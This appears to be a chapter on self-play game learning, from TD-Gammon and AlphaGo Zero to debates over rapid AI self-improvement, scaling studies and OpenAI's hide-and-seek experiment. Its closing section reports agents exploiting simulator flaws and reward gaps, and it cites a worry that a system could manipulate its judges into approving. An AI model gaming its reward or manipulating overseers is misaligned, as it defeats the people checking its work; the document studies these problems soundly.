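*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) described a neural network that scored backgammon positions. The program played both sides. After each roll, the network scored the position each legal move would lead to, and the program played the move with the best score. The network's weights were random at first, so the early games were aimless and could last several thousand moves, while people usually finish in 50 or 60.

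The learning procedure developed Samuel's idea of comparing an estimate with a later one. After each move it changed the weights $w$ by

$$w_{t+1}-w_t=\alpha\,(Y_{t+1}-Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k.$$

Here $Y_t$ is the network's estimate of the result at move $t$, and $\nabla_w Y_k$ is the direction to move the weights to raise the estimate at move $k$. The small number $\alpha$ keeps each correction small. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the correction reaches earlier positions. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the previous position gets half the correction and the one before that gets a quarter.

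At the end of the game, the procedure compared the last estimate with the actual result. This addressed the flaw Samuel had noticed in his reasoning, because an estimate that never changed would often be wrong when the game ended.

Tesauro first gave the network only the number of checkers at each location. After 200,000 games, a network with 40 internal units played at a strong intermediate level. It was about as good as his earlier program Neurogammon, which had learned from expert games and won the 1989 International Computer Olympiad. He then added Neurogammon's hand-made features to the input, and the program became much stronger. The versions that played champions therefore had some human knowledge of backgammon built in.

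TD-Gammon 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against three leading players. Version 2.0 lost 7 points over 38 games, and version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point. Because dice add luck, a few dozen games are too few to rank players this close, but the program's effect on expert play is good evidence of its strength. For 30 years, experts had played certain opening rolls by moving a checker to a spot where the opponent might well hit it. TD-Gammon's analysis favored a different move. A few top players tried it and won tournaments, and by 1995 the old move had almost disappeared from competition.

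Tesauro thought the dice were partly responsible for the success, because they produce varied positions during training and help even randomly played games to end. He warned that in a game without dice, a program training against itself might explore a narrow range of positions and develop a "horrible strategy" that still worked against itself in those positions. He suggested adding randomness from outside, for example by varying the starting position.

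### AlphaGo and move 37

Go has no dice, and the approach that worked in chess had failed in Go. A Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with about 35 legal moves and 80 moves per game in chess. Nobody had found a formula that scored Go positions well.

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind trained AlphaGo in several stages, beginning with human games. The researchers used 30 million positions from an online Go server to train a policy network to predict the expert's next move. It predicted correctly 57 per cent of the time on positions held back for testing. They then trained a copy of the network by self-play against randomly chosen earlier versions, and the improved copy won more than 80 per cent of its games against the original.

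A separate value network learned to predict the winner from a position. When the team trained it on complete human games, it memorized the results, and its error was twice as high on new games as on those it had seen. They solved this by training it on 30 million positions from self-play, each from a different game.

During play, a search used the policy network to pick moves worth examining, then scored the resulting positions with the value network and quick simulated games. The search worked better with the policy network that imitated people than with the stronger one from self-play. Silver and colleagues suggested this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on a single best one.

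AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to none in October 2015, and the following March it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game against Lee, on 10 March (Google, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, 2016), surprised the experts. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win.

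Google put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. The figure presumably came from a network trained on human moves, like the one that guided AlphaGo's search. If so, imitating human play gave AlphaGo almost no reason to consider the move, and it chose move 37 because the sequences of play that followed scored well. AlphaGo started by learning from human games, but it was not limited to moves that people would play.

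Google gave the same odds for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, the only one he won. So a move's rarity among human players is weak evidence of whether a machine is more original than a person.

### How AlphaGo Zero learns

In October 2017 Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, presented AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. They also dropped the hand-made features and the quick simulated games, and replaced the two networks with one. The network's input is the arrangement of black and white stones over the last eight positions, together with whose turn it is. It has two outputs:

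- **p**, a probability for each possible move, including passing
- *v*, a number between −1 and +1 that estimates whether the player to move will lose or win

To choose a move, the program carries out a search made up of many simulations. Each simulation has three steps:

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows the most promising move at each turn until it reaches a position that it has not yet evaluated.
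2. The network evaluates that position once, which gives a value and a new set of move probabilities.
3. The program goes back along the line it followed, adds one to each move's visit count, and updates each move's average value.

A move is promising if it has scored well so far, or if the network rates it highly and the search has rarely tried it. The program adds these two considerations together:

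$$Q+c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{\text{total visits to all moves}}}{1+N}$$

$Q$ is the move's average value so far, $P$ is the probability the network gives it, and $N$ is the number of times the search has visited it. The constant $c$ sets how much the search explores. As the search visits a move more, the move's bonus shrinks and its average value matters more.

At the end of the search, the program turns the visit counts into a new set of probabilities, which the paper calls **π**. These usually favor much stronger moves than the network's own probabilities, because the search has examined later positions. AlphaGo Zero uses them both to choose its move and to train the network.

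### One position, worked through

Suppose Black has three possible moves, A, B and C, and the network gives them probabilities of 60, 25 and 15 per cent. Move C begins a capture that the network does not recognize from the current position but scores correctly once the first stones have been played.

To keep the arithmetic short, the search in this example runs 10 simulations with $c = 1$. Each visit returns a value of −0.2 for A, 0 for B, and +0.4 for C. A move without visits counts as 0.

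The first three simulations go to A, B and A again. By then C's bonus has grown to 0.26, because the search has not tried it. B's total is 0.22 and A's is 0.15, so the fourth simulation goes to C. That simulation returns a value of +0.4, which keeps C ahead for the remaining six.

| Move | Network's probability | Average value | Visits | New training target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | −0.2 | 2 | 20% |
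| B | 25% | 0 | 1 | 10% |
| C | 15% | +0.4 | 7 | 70% |

The network's lowest-rated suggestion is now the clear favorite, and no person had to label it as correct. Black plays on, and the program stores the position and the new probabilities, then adds the winner when the game ends.

Training then adjusts the network's weights, written $\theta$, to reduce a quantity called the loss:

$$l=(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}+c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

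The squared difference $(z-v)^2$ measures how badly the network predicted the result $z$, which is +1 if the player to move won and −1 if that player lost. If the network scored this position at −0.1 and Black won, this part of the loss would be 1.21. Raising the estimate to +0.2 would cut it to 0.64.

The expression $-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}$ measures how far the network's probabilities are from those of the search. In the example it starts at 1.57, mostly because the network gave C only 15 per cent while the search gave it 70. It would fall to its minimum of 0.80 if the network's probabilities matched the search's 20, 10 and 70 per cent. The last term penalizes large weights, which makes the network less likely to memorize its training games. Its constant $c$, which is different from the $c$ in the search, was 0.0001.

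After many such adjustments, the network might give C a probability of 50 per cent as soon as a similar position arises. The next search can then use its simulations to explore what follows C, and may find even stronger play.

The search also depends on the network's value estimates. If the network overrated the positions after C, the search would recommend C and training would reinforce the mistake. The game's result can correct this, because the rules determine who won, but only if the opponent exploits C. In self-play, the opponent has the same weaknesses. Researchers later found a serious flaw of this kind in strong Go programs.

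### Running the loop

The best version so far played 25,000 games against itself in each round, using 1,600 simulations (about 0.4 seconds) per move. The network trained on positions drawn at random from the most recent 500,000 games. Every 1,000 training steps, a new version played 400 games against the current best and replaced it only if it won more than 55 per cent. A new version equal in strength to the current best would pass this test about one time in 50. Samuel had taken a similar precaution with Alpha and Beta.

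DeepMind added the kind of randomness that Tesauro had recommended for games without dice. For the first 30 moves of a self-play game, the program chose each move at random, in proportion to how often the search had visited it, instead of always playing the most visited one. It also mixed random noise, with a weight of one quarter, into the network's move probabilities at the start of every search, so that the search might try any legal move.

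### Three days, then forty

The first run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating rose smoothly, without the oscillations or sudden forgetting that earlier research had suggested. After 36 hours it had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, the version that had trained for several months and beaten Lee Sedol in Seoul. After 72 hours it played AlphaGo Lee under the conditions of the Seoul match and won 100 games to none. AlphaGo Zero ran on a single machine with four of Google's specialized chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

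The team then trained a larger network from scratch for about 40 days and 29 million games. This version beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same learning algorithm but started from human games and kept the hand-made features, and in January 2017 it had won 60 online games out of 60 against top professionals. The final tournament gave these ratings:

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
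| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day version | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network, without search | 3,055 |

On this scale, a gap of 200 points means the stronger player wins about 75 per cent of games. The 327-point gap between AlphaGo Zero and Master therefore predicts a win rate of about 86 per cent, close to the 89 per cent that AlphaGo Zero achieved. Silver and colleagues included the games against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in the calculation because ratings based only on AlphaGo's games against itself came out unrealistically high.

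The bottom row shows how much AlphaGo Zero still depended on search after training. Self-play had made its network good enough to guide a search to superhuman play, but without search the network rated 2,130 points lower, slightly below AlphaGo Fan.

The match against Master suggests that human games held the earlier programs back, but Master also differed in its input features and its use of quick simulated games. The team also trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to imitate human players. This network learned faster at first and predicted professional moves better, with 54.3 per cent correct against 49.0 for AlphaGo Zero, but within 24 hours of training AlphaGo Zero was beating it. Self-play therefore produced a better player than imitation did, but the comparison does not show whether a program with a human start and enough self-play would become equally strong.

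### What people still supplied

Silver and Hassabis (2017) called AlphaGo Zero a significant step towards algorithms that reach superhuman performance with no human input. The paper on the program specifies what people did provide. They gave it the rules of Go, which it used to work out the position after each move in its search and to score finished games. They also matched the network to the grid of the board and built in the knowledge that rotating or reflecting a Go position does not change its value. The program ended any game that reached 722 moves.

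This list covers only knowledge about Go. People also supplied knowledge about how to build learning systems. When the team tested several network designs on the same self-play games, a more modern type of network added over 600 Elo points, and combining the two networks into one added around 600 more. Together, these two engineering decisions added far more Elo than the final gap between AlphaGo Zero and Master.

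DeepMind's next programs relied on less game-specific knowledge. AlphaZero, introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) and described again in *Science* in 2018, played chess, shogi and Go. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), it slightly outperformed AlphaGo Zero even though it did not use Go's symmetries. Chess and shogi programs had long relied on methods designed for one game, and AlphaZero was the first program to be both general and strong. Shogi is a demanding test because it has roughly $10^{24}$ times as many possible positions as chess.

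AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while the leading chess program Stockfish examined 70 million. It made up for this by searching more selectively and judging positions differently. In one published game, AlphaZero had given up two pawns by move 20 without winning any material back. It was two points behind by Shannon's piece values, but it won on move 70.

MuZero looked ahead using a model of the game that it had learned itself, instead of the real rules that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero used. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes how the program turns an image of the board or screen into an internal state and predicts what follows from there. The model's internal rules need not resemble the real ones, as long as they lead to good plans. MuZero was also superhuman at chess, shogi and Go, and it achieved the best results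 of its time on Atari video games without being given their rules.

| Program | What people no longer supplied | What people still supplied about the game |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Human games, hand-made features | Rules for the search, symmetries of the board, the score |
| AlphaZero | Symmetries, a design for one game only | Rules for the search, the score |
| MuZero | Rules for the search | A working game to play, the score |

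MuZero still relied on the rules during training, because it played its training games in a real game or simulator that determined what happened after each move and who won. Playing these games could expose errors in its internal model.

The learning procedure, the goal and the game never changed in any of the three programs. AlphaGo Zero trained with the same loss function from its first day to its last, and people had decided in advance when its learning rate would drop. The program benefited from its own progress, since a better network made the search stronger and the search produced better training targets. But it did not become better at designing networks or learning procedures. Researchers disagree about how much its rapid progress shows about AI systems that might improve themselves more broadly.

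The programs also did not learn during their matches. AlphaGo Zero recorded new visit counts as it searched during a game, but its weights stayed the same. Lee Sedol's win in the fourth game did not change AlphaGo before the fifth. Because AlphaGo stayed the same throughout the match, DeepMind could later test AlphaGo Zero against the exact version that beat Lee.

Even move 37 was a new way to win a game that people had invented. Hassabis similarly writes that true invention would require a system to create a game as deep and elegant as Go.

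### What AlphaGo Zero learned about Go

During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people knew about Go. After three hours, it greedily tried to capture stones, as human beginners do. By 19 hours, its games showed the fundamentals of keeping groups of stones alive and controlling territory, and by 70 hours, it was fighting several complicated battles at once.

Go players learn standard sequences of corner moves called joseki. Silver and colleagues identified five common joseki that AlphaGo Zero found by itself and recorded when each first appeared. After 10 hours of training, the program most often played a weak corner move. At 47 hours, it most often played a corner invasion that is also common among professionals, but it later played a previously unknown variation more often.

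AlphaGo Zero also learned things in a different order from people. Ladders, which are capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, are among the first things human beginners learn, but AlphaGo Zero understood them only much later in its training. Partway through training, anyone who assumed that such a strong player must already know the basics could have been badly wrong.

### Looking for concepts inside AlphaZero

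Unlike the terms on Samuel's printouts, the weights in AlphaZero's network have no labels, so researchers had to examine the network's internals to find out what it had learned about chess.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), researchers used a method called probing. They recorded the numbers that the network's internal units produce for a position and tested whether these could predict the value of a human chess concept, such as king safety. If the prediction works on new positions, the network must carry information about the concept. Repeating the test at different stages of training shows when this information appears.

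Many human concepts could be predicted accurately, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game and nothing in its training rewarded human-like play. Many became predictable at around the same time, when AlphaZero's knowledge of openings was also developing quickly. The researchers also studied its openings and had an expert assess its self-play games from different stages of training.

A successful probe shows that information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it to choose moves. Probing also starts from concepts that people already have, so it cannot reveal new ones.

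*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) looked for those unnamed ideas. It first compared AlphaZero's games with human games and found features in AlphaZero's that the human games lacked. It then searched for new concepts without using a list of human ones, relying on AlphaZero's training history to select complex positions, and collected example positions for each concept.

Four of the world's top grandmasters studied these examples together with AlphaZero's play, and afterwards they did better on positions of the same kind. This is good evidence that people can learn at least some of what self-play discovered. But the test was small, and these players were among the people best able to pick up a chess idea from examples. They might learn to play a move in the right situations without being able to explain why it works.

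The researchers found only some of AlphaZero's concepts, and they note that a single plan may involve several at once. They also found that AlphaZero learned to evaluate positions assuming both sides play perfectly, while a person may prefer a move that is hard for a particular opponent to answer. Even a correct account of AlphaZero's evaluations may therefore sound strange to a grandmaster.

The two studies explain parts of AlphaZero's play, but neither would let a person predict its move in an unfamiliar position. They appeared in 2021 and 2023, years after AlphaZero learned chess in hours in 2017. Wiener had warned that people might understand a learning machine only after it had finished its task, and AlphaZero is a clear example of that delay. The delay did no harm because only chess games were at stake and the researchers could study saved versions of the program for as long as they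 liked.

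## The dispute over what AlphaGo Zero shows about rapid self-improvement

Within days of the AlphaGo Zero paper's publication in October 2017, people were arguing over whether it showed that a single AI system could gain ability so quickly that it overtook everyone else, a possibility they called "foom". People who expect this usually expect it to come from recursive self-improvement, in which a system's gains make it better at producing further gains. AlphaGo Zero never changed its own learning procedure, so part of the dispute was whether its progress was relevant at all.

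### Yudkowsky's case for sudden gains

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had debated the question with the economist Robin Hanson years earlier. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted the program as evidence for his side. As Yudkowsky recalled the debate, Hanson thought a system's basic design, or architecture, mattered less than accumulated knowledge of each field, and expected many companies to build specialized components and sell them to one another. This trade would keep any one laboratory from getting far ahead.

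AlphaGo Zero did not fit that picture well. DeepMind discarded all the knowledge of Go that players had built up over centuries and got a stronger program. The new design was also simpler than the old one and came from a single laboratory. Yudkowsky wrote that if nobody else could copy it, the reason was either Google's special chips or expertise that only DeepMind had.

He also stressed how quickly Go programs had improved. In about two years, they had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any person. He concluded that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM". He admitted that AlphaGo was clearly not a general AI and that he would have lost money betting against such fast progress. But he thought progress in Go should have looked different if AI abilities had to come slowly, one field at a time, with parts from a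 large market.

Yudkowsky expected the objection that Go is a closed system, and answered that people still needed centuries to learn it. That comparison leaves out how much each side practised. Someone who plays five games a day for 50 years finishes about 91,000 games. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million in the three days of its first run, or about 54 such careers, though people also learn from games they did not play. The program therefore learned fast partly because it could play games quickly, and a better architecture would not make trials quick in a field where each one takes months.

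### Hanson's reply

Hanson accepted that an economy based on AI could grow faster than today's, but he doubted that one system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. Computer science had long produced simple, general tools that far outperform people at particular tasks, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data. He regarded AlphaGo Zero as a welcome addition, but saw no reason to think it was the last tool needed.

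In Hanson's experience of software, people solve most problems with complicated combinations of simple tools, and the main difficulty is managing the complexity. He argued that a team that found the last missing tool would still have to build the combinations, so it would not leave everyone else behind. He thought the complexity of strong, broad systems such as the human brain was better evidence of how much complexity such systems need than one capable program with a narrow task. He judged that progress, averaged over all fields, was slow enough that human-level AI might take centuries.

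One reader objected that DeepMind had improved its program by removing parts, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that better systems need more complicated combinations. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, big, lumpy innovations that made a large difference to a system's performance could change Hanson's mind. DeepMind's two changes to the design of its network arguably qualify, but only within Go.

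Language models have since provided broader evidence. In a later comment on Yudkowsky's post, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that much of it also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, in which a simple, standard design with a great deal of computing beat many kinds of specialized programs. This supports Yudkowsky on simplicity and counts against Hanson's claim that breadth requires complicated combinations. Hanson's estimate of centuries also now looks much too long. But the models' success supports his view that accumulated knowledge is valuable, because they learned from an enormous amount of human writing, the kind of inherited knowledge that AlphaGo Zero did without.

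### Christiano's reading of the same loop

Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people want, saw AlphaGo Zero as a model for a possible safety method. The program uses search to improve on the move its network suggests, then trains the network on the result. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017) proposed using the same loop with a different way of improving on the first answer.

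Suppose someone asks a question-answering system whether a town should build a bridge. The system might split the question into cost, traffic and flood risk, answer each part, and combine the answers. Training would then teach it to give the combined answer in one step. The next time, it would start from better answers and could work through harder questions.

This loop is attractive because, unlike reinforcement learning, it does not start from a reward. Christiano thought it was unclear where to find a reward that faithfully tracks what people care about. His plan was to start with a system whose aims were already close enough to what people want, and to improve it only by methods that preserved those aims. He hoped that letting a system think longer would preserve those aims, but he did not think AlphaGo Zero's search would if it pursued a simple goal in the real world.

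His summary of the program contains a small mistake, which fig pointed out in *fig's shortform*. Christiano described the search as using a "rollout" to see who wins, but it was the earlier AlphaGo that used these quick simulated games. The mistake does not affect the analogy, which depends on search improving the network during training, as it did in AlphaGo Zero.

Yudkowsky made a more serious objection in a later exchange with Christiano that MIRI published. He argued that AlphaGo's training stays on target because its results are checked against an exact measure of winning. He asked readers to imagine a Go network that plays somewhat better the longer it runs. Engineers could train a second network to reach the first one's later conclusions immediately, and then repeat the process. Without an outside check on whether play was improving, the process would rely only on the networks' own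 evaluations, and there would be no reason to expect them to keep getting better.

Christiano agreed that his method could do no better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time, but he did not consider this a strong objection because he expected people who thought long enough to reach good enough answers. Yudkowsky also doubted that many small, well-meaning parts would add up to a well-meaning whole, since it might be that no part understood what the whole was doing. In MIRI's text, Christiano attributed much of this disagreement to different views of how far thinking can be broken into parts, and he hoped to settle it by experiment.

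Go cannot settle the dispute, because the rules of the game determine the winner even when both players move badly. No comparable rules determine whether an answer to a question about a bridge is correct, and Christiano's plan would depend on the quality of the human judgment it started from.

### Kissinger's essay

Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, brought the example to a much wider audience in The Atlantic. *How the Enlightenment Ends* (Kissinger, 2018) recalled a conference three years earlier at which a speaker described a program that had taught itself Go. Kissinger wondered whether human history might go the way of the Incas, who faced a Spanish culture they could not comprehend. He feared that AI might misinterpret instructions, change how people think and what they value, and reach its goals without being able to explain how.

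Kissinger said he lacked technical competence, and his description of the machines is unreliable in places:

| Kissinger's description | What the programs did |
|---|---|
| The Go program he heard about around 2015 learned from the rules and games against itself | The AlphaGo of that time first trained on 30 million positions from human games. The description fits AlphaGo Zero, which appeared in 2017 |
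| AlphaZero received only the rules of chess and mastered it in hours | This is right, although people also designed its network and learning procedure |
| AI "establishes its own objectives" | People fixed the goal of winning, and training never changed it |
| AI systems are in constant flux as they operate | AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero did not learn during their matches |

Kissinger's most important mistake is about objectives, because it suggests that machines will choose their own ends, while Wiener worried about the ends that people give them. Kissinger partly corrects himself later in the essay, where he observes that the Go program's only purpose is to win. The slow work of finding out what AlphaZero had learned about chess suggests that his worry about explanation has held up better.

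He asked the US government to consider a presidential commission of eminent thinkers, to make the subject a high national priority, and to start soon. The details he got wrong don't affect that recommendation, but it does rely on generalizing from board games to driverless cars, politics and war. He generalizes by asking where AI will be in five years if AlphaZero could master chess so quickly, and the answer depends on how much other fields resemble chess.

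### Which fields resemble Go

*AlphaGo Zero Is Not A Sign of Imminent Human-Level AI* (2018) places Go in the simplest category of AI problems. Go has no randomness or hidden information, its games end, and a computer can simulate and score them with little computation. According to the article, the only real difficulty is the huge number of possible moves.

Three of these conditions matter most for self-play: an accurate simulator, an exact goal, and trials that take so little compute that the program can run millions of them. Some fields outside games come close to meeting all three.

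| Field | Simulator | Goal | Cost of a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | The rules, which are exact | Winning, which is exact | A fraction of a second per move |
| Formal mathematics | A proof checker, which is exact | A valid proof of a stated theorem | Low |
| Programming | The computer that runs the code | Passing tests, which may miss faults | Low for short programs |
| New materials | Approximate models of physics | A measured property, such as strength | Low on a computer, high in a laboratory |
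| Health advice | No accurate model of a whole patient | Good health, which has no single measure | Weeks to years |

Formal mathematics is the closest match to Go. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, cite AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated another hundred million by working with a proof system. It was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But AlphaProof still started from human proofs, and a proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid but not whether the theorem was worth proving.

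Fast progress in Go is therefore good evidence that AI could progress quickly in mathematics, and fairly good evidence for programming where the tests are thorough. It is much weaker evidence for medicine or government, where mistakes can do serious harm and people disagree about the goal. But an AI system might affect these fields indirectly, because better mathematics and software could help researchers build better simulators or AI systems without huge numbers of experiments on patients.

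### Does self-play speed up or level off?

Researchers have since measured how much stronger AlphaZero-like programs become with more computing power. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 of them to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Hex can be played on boards of any size, and an existing program plays perfectly on boards up to nine by nine, so Jones could measure how far each new program fell short of perfect play.

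With very little compute, the programs played no better than chance. Past a certain threshold, each tenfold increase in training compute raised the best program's strength by about 500 Elo points, until it reached perfect play. Increasing the board size by one multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. The curves were smooth, without the jump in strength that Jones had thought might occur if a program suddenly found a key idea.

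Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found a similar pattern in Connect Four and Pentago. They gave each player a strength $\gamma$, so that a player's expected score is its own strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. For the best programs at each amount of training compute $C$,

$$\gamma\propto C^{0.55}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{Elo}=400\log_{10}\gamma+\text{constant}.$$

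Ten times the computing therefore adds 220 Elo points (400 × 0.55), which gives the stronger program an expected score of about 78 per cent against the weaker one.

Suppose a laboratory trains on the same machines every day and follows this curve. It gains 220 points between day 1 and day 10, another 220 by day 100, and another 220 by day 1,000. In practice, a single program would fall behind the curve, because the curve joins the best results from networks of different sizes. To keep the rating rising steadily, the laboratory would have to keep multiplying its computing power, which self-play does not provide.

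Whether progress slows also depends on the scale used to measure playing strength. Neumann and Gros used Jones's results to calculate an exponent of about 1.3 for Hex. Doubling the computing would multiply playing strength, measured by $\gamma$, by about 2.5, so strength by that measure grows faster than computing. The same programs' progress appears to slow on the Elo scale, which is logarithmic. Neither scale measures how useful a gain would be outside the game.

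Larger networks do not always help either. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained networks of increasing size on checkers (Samuel's game) and the board game Oware. Playing strength rose with size and then fell. The programs still had room to improve, since Oware programs with different training settings reached higher ratings. In both games, many lines of play lead to a fairly small set of endings, so the same late positions come up often. The larger networks became better at judging these positions but worse at judging early ones, which matter more.

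These studies are evidence against the idea that a self-play loop speeds up on its own, at least in Elo terms. They are weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's argument, which was about improvements in design. At the rate Jones found in Hex, a gain of 600 Elo points would take about 16 times as much computing, and at the rate for Connect Four, more than 500 times as much. DeepMind got gains of about that size in Go from each of its two changes to the network, which were devised by people rather than by the programs. The comparison is rough because the games differ, but it suggests that one good design idea can improve play as much as a large increase in computing.

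Jones's work is also relevant to Yudkowsky's claim that gains would be concentrated in one place. By 2021 a single researcher could train a program to play perfectly on a nine-by-nine Hex board in under three hours with one graphics card. Hex on a board that size is far easier to master than Go, but the result shows that researchers outside DeepMind could soon use the method.

### The "Era of Experience"

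David Silver, who played a central role in AlphaGo and its successors, now wants to apply their learning method far beyond games. In their 2025 paper, Silver and Sutton concede that self-play programs never moved from simulators, where problems are closed and rewards are exact, to the real world. Language models gained breadth from human data, but a system that learns from people has trouble discovering what people do not know.

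They propose AI systems that learn for months or years from the effects of their own actions. They argue that the reward should come from these effects, because an expert who judges a plan in advance may reject one that would have worked. For example, a language tutor could learn from its student's exam results, and a system for reducing global warming could learn from carbon dioxide measurements.

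Silver and Sutton recognize that a system maximizing one such number may not do what its user wants. They suggest using a second neural network to choose and combine the measurements. If a user asks to get fitter, the network might base the reward on heart rate, sleep and steps. The user would report how satisfied they were, and this feedback would adjust the reward and help "identify and correct any misalignment". Silver and Sutton expect a small amount of human feedback to guide a large amount of independent learning.

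This is an improvement on a goal that nobody can change, like the one in Wiener's bottle factory. If the fitness program makes someone's knee hurt, they can say so the same day. But the correction depends on the user noticing the harm, and some harms take years to appear. The feedback also becomes something for the system to maximize. In the exchange MIRI published, Yudkowsky said he would expect a system much smarter than its judges to manipulate them into approving. Silver and Sutton's proposal would need some protection against this, especially because their systems would keep learning while in use.

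Learning from the world would also be much slower than the self-play that impressed people in 2017. A thousand copies of a health program could follow a thousand patients at once, but they would still have to wait a year to find out how those patients felt a year later.

### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver left DeepMind to pursue this approach at his own company in London, Ineffable Intelligence. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* describes the company's aim as an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". Silver considers language models fundamentally limited because they are built on human knowledge. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and Silver's co-author, shares his doubts. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, Sutton predicted that people would one day see language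 models as a "momentary fixation of the world".

Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April to test the idea, at a valuation of $5 billion, and that this was the largest seed investment ever made in Europe. In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. By September it had hired six people it calls cofounders, four of them from DeepMind. One is Wojciech Czarnecki, who described the spinning-top shape of games. Kahn notes that he and two of the others worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which learned to play StarCraft II.

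Sutton holds that the world is far more complex than any simulator, which makes the company's task hard. If he is right, a system that practises only in simulators will master them but may still fail outside them, while one that learns in the real world will face slow trials and make mistakes with real consequences. AlphaZero faced neither problem because it practised the same game it would later play.

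The company's results could therefore test the 2017 dispute better than another board game would. If a system that learned without human data became capable across many fields, that would strongly support Yudkowsky's view that a lack of inherited knowledge is a weak barrier to rapid gains. If it needed a specially built simulator and reward for each field, its progress would look much more like the slow accumulation of parts that Hanson expected.

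## Unintended strategies and conventions in hide-and-seek, bargaining and Diplomacy

Chess and Go suit self-play partly because their rules define winning exactly and the other player is always an opponent. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI and Facebook (now Meta) tried self-play in games where one of these conditions did not hold. Some programs found gaps in the reward or the simulator and earned points in ways nobody had planned. Others settled on conventions that worked only with copies of themselves.

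### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated arena in which one to three hiders play against one to three seekers. The arena contains walls, two ramps and three to nine movable boxes. Players can move around, grab objects, and lock them in place so that the other team cannot move them. Each game lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, nobody earns reward and the seekers cannot move, which gives the hiders time to prepare.

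After that, the hiders get +1 at each step if they are all out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. A player that strays too far outside the 18-by-18-meter play area gets −10. Players get no direct reward for using boxes or ramps. All the players share one network, so the hiders and seekers improve together.

| Stage | New strategy | Games played by then |
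|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase, hiders run away | Early in training |
| 2 | Hiders build forts from boxes and lock them | About 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers move ramps up to the forts and jump in | About 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | About 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers ride on boxes to reach the forts | About 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock every box before building | About 458 million |

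The figure for the last stage comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, and all the figures are approximate. In a separate measurement, Baker and colleagues found that their standard model took 132 million games, or 34 hours of training, to reach stage 4.

The researchers expected stage 4 to be the last, because the hiders had taken away the seekers' only tool. About 270 million games later, the seekers started bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing the ramp, stepping onto the box and riding it to the fort, which the researchers called box surfing. This worked because players in the simulator moved by applying a force to themselves, whether or not they were touching the ground, so a player who stood on a box and held on to it moved the box too. A real person standing on a crate cannot drag it along by pulling on it, because their feet push back as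 hard as their hands pull.

Packt Hub lists three more exploits that OpenAI reported. In rare cases, hiders with no penalty for leaving the play area learned to take a box and run with it endlessly. Hiders also used flaws in the simulated contact between objects to get rid of the ramps. Seekers found that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle launched them into the air. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not known its environment supported some of the strategies.

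The researchers dealt with the running by adding the 10-point penalty. They left box surfing in, and the hiders developed a partial defense by learning to lock the boxes. Their reward kept falling even after that, probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock every box.

### Specification gaming

The hiders that ran away are the clearest case here of specification gaming, which means earning the written reward in an unintended way. They were rewarded for staying out of sight, and they did, but the designers had also wanted the game to stay inside the arena and had not specified that. The reward was nearly right, unlike in Samuel's give-away checkers, where a reversed sign would reverse the whole goal.

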